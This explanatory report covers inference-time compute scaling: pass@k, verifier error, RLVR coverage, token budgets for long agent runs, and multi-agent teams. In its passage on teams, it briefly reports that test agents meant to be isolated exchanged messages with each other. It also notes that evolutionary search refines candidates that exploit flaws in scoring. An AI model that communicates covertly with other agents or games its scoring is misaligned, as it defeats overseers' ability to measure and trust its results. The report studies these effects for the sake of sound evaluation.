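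The best number of attempts can be very small if accepting a wrong answer does harm. Stroebl and colleagues scored each accepted right answer as +1 and each accepted wrong answer as −4. Even without counting the computation used, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they compared. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for wrong answers was small, the best number was much higher for some models. There is a ceiling, as a matter of arithmetic, for any verifier that accepts some wrong answers, but its height depends on the model, the tasks and the verifier.

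The ceiling was high in a simulation from *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which used Llama 3.1 8B on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. With a perfect verifier and an average of three attempts per question, the better of two methods for allocating attempts solved 99.0%. With a verifier that accepted 8% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of right ones, it solved 94.4%, the same as with two attempts per question. This verifier accepted wrong answers eight times as often as the one in the worked example, but few wrong answers reached it because the model got most questions right on the first attempt. Very large budgets are mostly for problems with a low *p*, which need a far stricter verifier. Proof-checking software comes closest to that standard.

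An error in the answer key has the same effect as a lax verifier. Brown and colleagues found one GSM8K problem whose official answer was wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, but the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave it at least three times. At a large enough *k*, only the weaker model gets credit for the problem, because its mistakes sometimes match the wrong official answer.

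### Best-of-k on RE-Bench

Selection is easy when an agent can measure its own results. RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of open-ended machine-learning engineering, gives each solution a graded score, such as how fast a program runs. Best-of-k on such a task means making *k* attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. According to Becker, METR staff thought the tasks were far beyond models of the time, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expected the gains from extra attempts to level off quickly. The early graphs instead showed steady improvement, with perhaps a slight flattening between 12 and 20 attempts. When the staff collected more data, the gains still didn't level off.

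Agents on RE-Bench can typically see their scores as they work, so the gains from repeated attempts are achievable in practice. A harness could run many short attempts in sequence and submit the one with the best score, without using any hidden answers. By contrast, Becker notes that the score from a single attempt usually plateaus as the attempt runs longer, even on a logarithmic time axis.

Steady gains from best-of-k don't necessarily mean that the agent is learning. If scores across attempts follow a bell curve, the best of 4 attempts is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 8 is 1.42, the best of 16 is 1.77 and the best of 32 is 2.07. Each doubling adds slightly less than the one before, but over a few dozen attempts the curve is hard to tell from a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The observed gains are good evidence against a quick plateau, but only for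 tasks with a visible score. If that score is noisy, some of the gain will disappear on a rerun, as it did for the two oldest models in METR's NanoGPT experiment.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The idea that many attempts reveal hidden ability has led to a dispute about how models learn to reason. Developers train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier decides which answers earn a reward. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared open models before RLVR, called base models, with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better at small *k*, but the base models overtook them, often within tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base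 model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at *k* = 128.

A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross. A base model solves one problem with *p* = 0.1 and another with *p* = 0.01. Training raises the first probability to 0.6 and lowers the second to 0.0001. The average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 30%, but the average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%, because the trained model almost never solves the second problem.

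Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR made models more likely to use reasoning they already had and didn't give them new reasoning. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics exam, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. In one training experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve. On this view, a base model's score at large *k* indicates latent ability that a single attempt rarely shows.

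The main objection is that a large *k* also rewards lucky guesses, like those of the program that prints random numbers. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so such a program has a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ instead, the share of problems for which at least a proportion τ of the attempts are correct. With τ set at 5%, random guessing on AIME would score close to zero. Measures of this kind changed the rankings of several RLVR methods. But Cover@τ also gives no credit for a sound solution that appears once in a thousand attempts, so it measures how reliably a model solves problems and can't show which problems it is able to solve at all.

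Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On 25 GSM8K problems, the base model succeeded in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. On AIME 2024 the figure was five out of six, after they excluded an ambiguous case. They found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the AIME check is too small to show how much of the base model's lead there was real.

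*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion by counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning were correct. By this measure, one 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR scored higher than its base model at every *k* up to 1,024. The result depends on how accurately the verifier judged the reasoning. With 1,024 attempts per problem, even a low rate of wrongly accepted reasoning could affect it.

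Token limits can also produce a crossover. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared a small RLVR model with its base model on 1,000 prompts. A limit of 8,000 tokens per answer cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's. A limit of 16,000 cut off 15.5% and 1.9%. These cutoffs hurt the base model most at *k* = 1, because with many attempts the answers that finish can make up for those that don't. The curves might then cross even if training had changed little besides answer length. Most of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues used a limit of 16,384 tokens.

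Other work has supported their account for short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, always choosing the most likely next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when it sampled 64 answers to each. The paper also found that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

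*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the limit. A model that never produces a correct attempt at a problem during training never receives a reward for it, so it learns nothing from the hardest problems. The paper argues that ordering the training problems in a curriculum can overcome this. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the losses occur because the model may settle on a wrong approach during training before a rare correct one has appeared. It predicts that the losses will be mostly on problems at the edge of the base model's ability.

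Evidence that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve is harder to compare. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning keeps the trained model ahead of its base model. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models stayed clearly ahead of their base models outside mathematics, but the comparison stopped at *k* = 16 attempts, too few to rule out the base models overtaking them with more.

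The studies show that short RLVR training can raise pass@1 while reducing coverage in small and medium-sized open models. They don't show that every trained model is limited to what its base model can do, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. Even a rare success matters to a tester if the reasoning is sound, because further training may make such successes reliable.

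### Correcting for single runs and lucky maxima

Testing one model once on each question understates the ability of a group of models to solve questions with repeated attempts. But if testers run many models several times and report the best result for each question, they overstate that ability, because the best result is partly luck. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and each makes ten attempts, the highest observed success rate will be about 79% on average, even though every model's true rate is 50%.

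In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Fowler, Smith and colleagues tried to correct for both errors. Most of them work at Martian, a company that develops software for choosing among models. They ran 21 models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks. From these runs they estimated the score of a perfect router, which would send each question to the model with the highest true success rate on it. To remove the effect of luck, they measured how the apparent score fell as the number of runs grew and extrapolated to an unlimited number. They compared the result with a statistical model of question difficulty and each model's strengths.

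The correction lowered the estimate for BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 53.6% to 49.1%, but it lowered the average score only slightly, from 89.4% to 88.8%. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. The paper describes the gain from routing as a 54% reduction in errors, which is the average of the reductions on the separate benchmarks. The average error rate fell by 36%, from 17.6% to 11.2%.

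Its subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, refers to a more generous calculation in which every model attempts every question ten times and a perfect, free judge picks a correct answer if any of the 210 attempts produced one. The average score rises to 95.2%, and the average reduction in errors to 82%. The abstract presents its comparisons as being at matched cost, but the paper's table puts the average cost per question at $9.34 for this procedure, about 55 times the $0.17 for the best single model. Fowler and colleagues say a more efficient procedure could lower the cost, and acknowledge that real judges make mistakes and cost money.

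The correction for luck also leaves lucky guesses in the 82% figure. The procedure scores 100% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, but ten random guesses at a question would include the right option 94% of the time. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is more informative because its tasks are hard to complete by guessing. The best single model solved 40.8% of those tasks at $2.61 each, perfect routing would have solved 49.0%, and ten attempts by every model with a perfect judge would have solved 74.2% at $122.89 each.

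## Longer runs by a single agent

Repeated attempts start from the same prompt, so nothing an agent finds out in one attempt helps it in the next. In a single long run, the agent can build on its earlier work, for example by testing a program it has written and fixing its faults. A longer run only helps if the agent keeps making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, says that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work, recovered badly from failures or planned poorly.

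### What keeps a run going

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the window was 200,000 tokens for at least one model. A growing conversation eventually fills the window, so their harness used compaction, in which the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier turns whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens.

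Compaction also makes the budget last longer, because the model re-reads less text on each turn. In the date-handling example, the conversation would reach 130,000 tokens after 125 turns, and the run would have used about 8.4 million tokens in total. Under a cap of 10 million, the remaining budget would allow only 11 more turns. If a summary cut the conversation to 10,000 tokens, it would allow about 44, even after subtracting the tokens used to write the summary. However, the agent may lose any detail the summary leaves out.

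Most benchmarks accept one answer per run and end the run once it is submitted, even if budget remains. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions. After each one, the harness prompted the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. A correct answer ended the run if the model was receiving oracle feedback. Without feedback, the model saw only the message "Your answer has been saved".

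An agent in this position can waste its budget by repeatedly submitting the same answer. To prevent this, a second model compared the submissions whenever the agent had made at least three in a row without using a tool. If they all meant the same thing, the harness stopped the run. On FrontierMath, the check applied even if the agent had used tools between submissions.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

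McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks with these methods. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made five runs per task with oracle feedback and five without, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. They also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which covered a partly different set of models and always included oracle feedback. One benchmark was a set of 71 hacking exercises with a cap of 50 million tokens per run, and the other was The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with a cap of up to 100 million.

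For the five main benchmarks, they measured how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and their own cap. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of changes to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert-level questions from many fields. The last column of the table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, because the gap between them varies widely across benchmarks.

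| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
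| HealthBench (hard questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ± figures appear to describe how much the gain varied between models. For FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, they are almost as large as the gains, so the average gain is a poor predictor of any one model's gain. The FrontierMath result is also the least certain because it is based on only 12 tasks, all public, and some may have been in the newer models' training data.

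TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget grew by less than half, and it gained more per tenfold increase than Humanity's Last Exam. Its usual budget of 7.3 million tokens is also a generous estimate. The benchmark limits time instead of tokens, and the models had used roughly that many tokens after 3.3 hours, which is the longest limit for any task. The median limit is 15 minutes. Starting from a smaller budget gives a much larger gain. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

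Scores on HealthBench barely improved, although the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Agents had no tools for HealthBench's medical questions. But they had none for Humanity's Last Exam either, and scores there rose considerably, so the ability to run checks can't be the whole explanation.

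### When a curve counts as flat

The plateau test that McFadyen and colleagues used, with its threshold of 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, compares the scores at the full cap and at half of it:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points. Dividing by log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.30 converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 60.0% at 5 million tokens to 60.2% at 10 million, g is about 0.7 and the curve counts as flat. If it rises to 60.4%, g is about 1.3 and the curve counts as still rising.

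By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. Two of the five models on The Last Ones levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been unable to get any further, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

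The results for SWE-Bench Pro followed no clear pattern, perhaps because its average slope was almost exactly at the threshold. Even with 500 runs per model and feedback condition, a curve is below the threshold if the last doubling adds one success and above it if the doubling adds two, so labeling a curve "flat" or "still rising" means little for this benchmark.

A flat curve also doesn't show what the model could do in a different harness. Without feedback, the rule against repetition ended 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, 94% on FrontierMath, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam and every run on HealthBench. A higher budget cap wouldn't have changed those runs, because they stopped before reaching the existing one. On these benchmarks, the plateau largely marks the point where the models had no new answers under these instructions. Better tools or another prompt might have produced more. On TerminalBench,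 by contrast, about a third of the runs without feedback used their whole budget.

The rule uses a model to judge whether two answers are equivalent, and the model may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can achieve.

### How newer models improved

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that its predecessor couldn't, or because it solves the same tasks more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measure the first by reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, and the second by reliability, the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. They also measure efficiency, the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

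For example, suppose an older model can solve half the tasks in a benchmark, each in 60% of runs. Ignoring tasks it solved only once, its score is 30%. A newer model that can solve 70% of the tasks, each in 80% of runs, scores 56%. If the newer model were only more efficient than the older one, it would score the same 30% with fewer tokens, and its curve would shift left without ending any higher.

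The researchers estimated how each measure changed with a model's release date for tasks of average difficulty. The table gives the estimated differences between the oldest and newest models on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Reach (percentage points) | Reliability (percentage points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| AISI's hacking exercises | +49 | +22 | −75% |
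| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

They concluded that newer models' gains came more from reach and reliability than from efficiency. Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking exercises, reach and reliability improved more on harder tasks.

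The saving on the hacking exercises was substantial, though, and was still about 60% on the 27 exercises that every model could solve. The three measures also overlap, because a more efficient model can finish harder tasks before it reaches the cap, and those tasks count towards its reach. The analysis is good evidence that newer models do more than finish the same work sooner, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each source.

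AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### The value of feedback

Allowing more than one submission raised the score on all five main benchmarks, but feedback made a large difference on only one of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that further submissions added 25.2 points to the first submission's score with oracle feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, the differences between the gains with and without feedback were not statistically significant.

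Part of the effect on Humanity's Last Exam probably comes from the rule that the harness stops a run when the model repeats an answer. Without feedback, a model has no particular reason to change its answer, so it repeats it and the run ends. A model told that its answer is wrong is more likely to try another. The extra submissions were largely short answers to the same question, and it took 12 or 13 of them to get 90% of the total gain, whereas three were enough on FrontierMath and HealthBench.

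Repeated guesses give a lenient grader more chances to accept a wrong answer, so the researchers compared the model that graded answers to Humanity's Last Exam with two stronger models. The grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so false successes can't account for the gains. But it rejected 22 of 184 right answers. With oracle feedback, a model whose right answer was rejected would have been told to abandon it.

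Even the gains without feedback depend on someone recognising the right answer, because the main score gives credit if any submission in the run is correct. For HealthBench, where answers earn partial credit, the score uses the best submission. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores dropped most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro and attribute this to models keeping correct answers once they had found them. That would explain why counting only the last submission made no difference, but not why counting only the first made none, since further submissions without feedback had added 12.7 points.

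A small pilot suggested that another model could choose among the submissions well enough to recover much of the lost score on some benchmarks. Until someone tests this more widely, the main scores are best read as estimates of what the agents could achieve with a reliable verifier.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues used the same data to compare one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same total token budget equally. With a cap of 10 million tokens, the long run had all 10 million and each shorter run had 1 million. They counted the task as solved by the shorter runs if any of the ten succeeded.

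| Benchmark | One run with the full budget | Ten runs with a tenth each |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Splitting the budget helped a great deal on the two benchmarks whose questions are answered without tools. Each attempt is short, so a tenth of the budget is still plenty. On the other three benchmarks, an agent has to do a lot of work before it can succeed, and ten short runs overtook one long run only near the cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did so between 23 million and 30 million total tokens.

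Splitting generally helped newer models less, and some did worse. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved fewer problems in ten short runs than in one long run. Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. These models evidently used long runs well, and lost more from shorter runs than they gained from fresh starts. The FrontierMath comparison is fragile, however, because with 12 problems and six models, the average advantage of ten runs amounts to two extra solutions out of a possible 72.

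Some of the large gain from splitting on HealthBench may be due to luck in the grading. The model that graded the answers often disagreed with stronger graders. On answers where the stronger graders roughly agreed with each other, it scored 17% at least 20 points too high and 18% at least 20 points too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out over many submissions. They would cancel in an average, but this score counts a task as solved if any of ten runs passes a threshold, so one overly generous grade can be enough.

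### Hacking exercises at 50 million tokens

AISI's earlier work with Irregular showed that common budget limits were too small for some cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from November 2025 onwards gained more from the extra budget than older ones did. AISI couldn't precisely separate the model's contribution from the harness's, and had too few runs to calculate exact success rates.

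Individual runs were affordable. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost up to $20 for most tasks and close to $100 for a few hard ones. A full test costs much more because it needs many tasks and several runs of each.

AISI recommends choosing a budget by looking at Irregular's cost per success, which is the cost-of-pass calculated from actual runs. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds, and also when it is very large, because much of the money goes to runs that have already failed beyond recovery. It is lowest at a budget somewhere in between, and AISI suggests that finding that budget can maximise the capability estimate without overspending.

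The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can greatly understate capability, though. In the invented example of five runs at the date-handling task, the runs would use 1.5 million tokens per success under a cap of 300,000 tokens and 5.4 million under a cap of 10 million. But only one of the five runs succeeds under the smaller cap, compared with four under the larger one. Tokens per success is therefore a more suitable measure for someone buying solutions than for someone testing what a model can do.

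### Rebuilding whole programs

Runs in MirrorCode are much longer than any discussed so far. In this benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, most attempts in the original study had a budget of 1 billion tokens. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. By comparison, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1–10 per task.

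The agent can run the original program and read its documentation. It can test its own version as often as it likes against a set of example tests, so it always has something to work on. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests on average, which stops an agent from passing by storing the expected outputs. The agent's version must pass every test, including the hidden ones. The harness is simple, with one agent, ordinary programming tools and compaction.

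Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2–17 weeks. That work would cost between $12,000 and $102,000 at 40 hours a week and the $150 an hour that METR used for NanoGPT. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure. A single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would have cut that run off.

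At the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* noted that no model could yet rebuild the most complex programs. Clark (2026) quotes an estimate from the benchmark's creators that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, succeeding only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

Since the programs are public, the models have probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that agents had succeeded on some programs without signs of memorisation and failed on others where there were such signs. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the results as a whole, although it may have raised the scores. A reader of the newsletter also objected that the programs break down into many small, standard functions with exact specifications, which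 is ideal for a language model. This limits how far the results apply to ordinary software projects, where nobody has written down exactly what the program should do. The results still show that a single agent can make use of hundreds of dollars of compute when it has a precise target and can check its progress.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

On some tasks, a model does worse the longer it reasons. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to bring out this effect. One kind of question asks how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but includes irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned longer.

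The model's written reasoning suggests that this happened because it tried to use everything in the prompt. It would consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant numbers. When a question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, models often applied the puzzle's complicated solution to what was actually a trivial question.

Longer reasoning could also lead a model away from a sensible first guess. When asked to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, Opus 4 at first relied mainly on study hours, the best predictor in the data. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

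In some experiments, Gema and colleagues asked the model for more or less reasoning. In others, they let the model decide how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. Accuracy often fell more with longer reasoning in the second kind of experiment. When the fruit questions included five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

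But that comparison doesn't show that length caused the errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes another explanation, suggested by Muennighoff and colleagues, that a model reaches the answer quickly when it starts well and writes more when it starts badly and has to recover. The experiments in which researchers asked for longer reasoning are better evidence of cause, and their results were mixed. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning when the distraction was computer code, and none of the models got worse with more reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

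Two follow-ups from 2026 report similar problems, but only in models from 2025. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in the Noise* that irrelevant or misleading material lowered every model's average score, and that accuracy fell further as the reasoning became longer. Giving a model tools and several steps to work with improved its results when the input was clean but worsened them when it wasn't, partly because the agent trusted whatever its tools returned. This matters for long runs because the agent collects a lot of material that may be irrelevant or wrong.

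*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reported that two open models, tested on 60 competition problems, sometimes abandoned correct answers when made to keep reasoning. One model's accuracy rose to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% at 16,000, a difference of about half a problem. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Beyond 1,000 tokens, it lists 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, a net gain of 111 correct answers on a set of 60 problems. The paper is therefore weak evidence that longer reasoning generally lowers accuracy.

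It is therefore unclear whether the leading models of 2026 still have this weakness. The closest evidence is the HealthBench result from McFadyen and colleagues, whose models included two from 2026 and often replaced good answers with worse ones. The decline is also compatible with the gains from long agent runs, because Gema and colleagues studied reasoning of up to about 16,000 tokens before a single answer, while an agent that uses millions of tokens spreads them over many turns and can run tests in between.

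The usual inference-scaling curve can never fall, so testers who want to detect a decline in performance at larger budgets need to record the answer the model would give at each budget and score only that answer.

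## Many agents working together

A single agent on a long run has one context window and does one thing at a time. A team of agents has several windows and can work on several parts of a task at once, but its members use tokens to share their findings. Whether a team is a good use of compute depends mostly on the task.

### Four ways to organise a team

In the simplest arrangement, agents attempt the task separately, and a vote, a set of tests or another model picks one of the answers. This suits tasks where attempts are short and there is a good verifier. Much of the compute goes to repeated work, because every agent has to go through the same early steps and cannot learn from the dead ends others have explored.

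The pass@k formula assumes that the agents work independently. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated test agents had exchanged messages, so testers can't assume that parallel runs are independent. Copying would badly distort a success rate. If ten agents working alone each have a 10% chance of solving a task, there is a 65% chance that at least one solves it. If that agent passed its answer to the rest, the tester would record ten successes out of ten.

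A team can instead have a lead agent that divides the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such team, which answers users' questions by searching the web. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context window. It then writes separate instructions for several subagents, often three to five, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines the findings and either sends out more subagents or passes everything to another agent, which adds citations.

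Using a lead agent with subagents suits wide searches whose parts don't depend on each other. The team found the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, while a single agent searching step by step failed. The arrangement wastes compute when the lead agent divides the work badly. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. In another case, the subagents received a vague instruction about the semiconductor shortage, and one studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent also has to wait for the slowest subagent in each batch.

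Agents can coordinate without a leader if they all read and write a shared record, such as a code repository, a task list or the transcript of a debate. Each agent reads the record, does useful work that no other agent is doing, and adds the result. This suits large jobs with many small parts, especially if each part can be tested. The amount of reading can grow much faster than the team. In a debate where every agent reads every other agent's latest answer, five agents read 20 answers per round and ten agents read 90. Agents that edit the same files can also undo each other's work.

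Evolutionary search starts with a pool of candidate solutions, such as versions of a program, and an automatic way to score them. The harness picks some of the best candidates, prompts the model to change or combine them, scores the results and keeps the best for the next round, so small improvements can build on each other. The method suits problems where scoring is quick and a partial improvement earns a higher score, such as making a program run faster. If the score is only "right" or "wrong", a promising wrong answer scores the same as a hopeless one, and the search is little better than repeated guessing. The search also wastes compute when the pool fills up with near-copies of one solution. A flaw in the scoring is especially harmful because the search keeps and refines candidates that exploit it.

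### One agent with the same tokens

A team of agents may beat a single agent only because it used more tokens. To show that coordination helped, an experiment must compare the team with one agent that has the same model, tools and total tokens. Most demonstrations of agent teams lack this control.

Anthropic reported that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal research test. It did not report how a single agent scored with the same number of tokens. Anthropic said that an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help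 use enough tokens to solve the problem.

A team of agents has a real benefit if it can spend tokens that a single agent can't, for example because the single agent's context window fills up. But compaction might have let one agent keep going, or four separate attempts might have done as well as the team. Since one long run is sometimes better than several short ones and sometimes worse, a fair test should compare the team with both approaches, each using the team's total token budget.

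The fair comparison can be much larger than it looks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a proposed method for testing agent teams, calculates how many separate answers cost as many tokens as one debate. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, where each agent reads the others' answers from the previous round, the number is

k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

Here r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and the answer. With five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as the answers, r is 0.5 and k is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20, so the debate should be compared with a vote among 20 separate answers.

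The token budgets don't always have to be equal. If a method without communication does at least as well as the team with the same number of tokens or fewer, communication hasn't helped. To show that communication has helped, the team must beat a method without communication that used at least as many tokens as the team did.

Whether debate among agents appears to help depends on what it is compared with. Results from Choi and colleagues (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, cover 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among the answers those agents gave before the debate 74.7%. The debate used extra tokens and was less accurate than the vote.

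### Divisible and sequential tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest controlled comparison, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of team. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout and gave each team the same total step limit as a single agent. The table shows two of the four kinds of team. Changes are relative, so +81% on Finance Agent means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

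| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with separate agents | Change with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
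| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The records of the runs suggest why the results for finance and planning differed so much. To analyse a merger, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations, and the lead agent could then combine their findings. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work.

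Teams whose members discussed the task without a leader did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%), but scored 42% lower on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

The harness joined the separate agents' outputs without voting or trying to pick the best, so their poor results are weak evidence about repeated attempts in general. The lead agent's loss on SWE-bench Verified amounts to only about three results out of 160, from eight models on 20 tasks each.

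Giving teams and single agents the same number of steps also doesn't give them the same number of tokens. Kim and colleagues say in one passage that they matched total tokens, but they estimate elsewhere that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, and that teams with a lead agent used about 3.9 times as many. If those ratios held on each benchmark, the losses on PlanCraft would be strong evidence against using teams for such tasks, since the teams did worse despite using more tokens. The gains on Finance Agent would be weaker evidence for teams, because a single agent with 3.9 times the tokens might have improved too.

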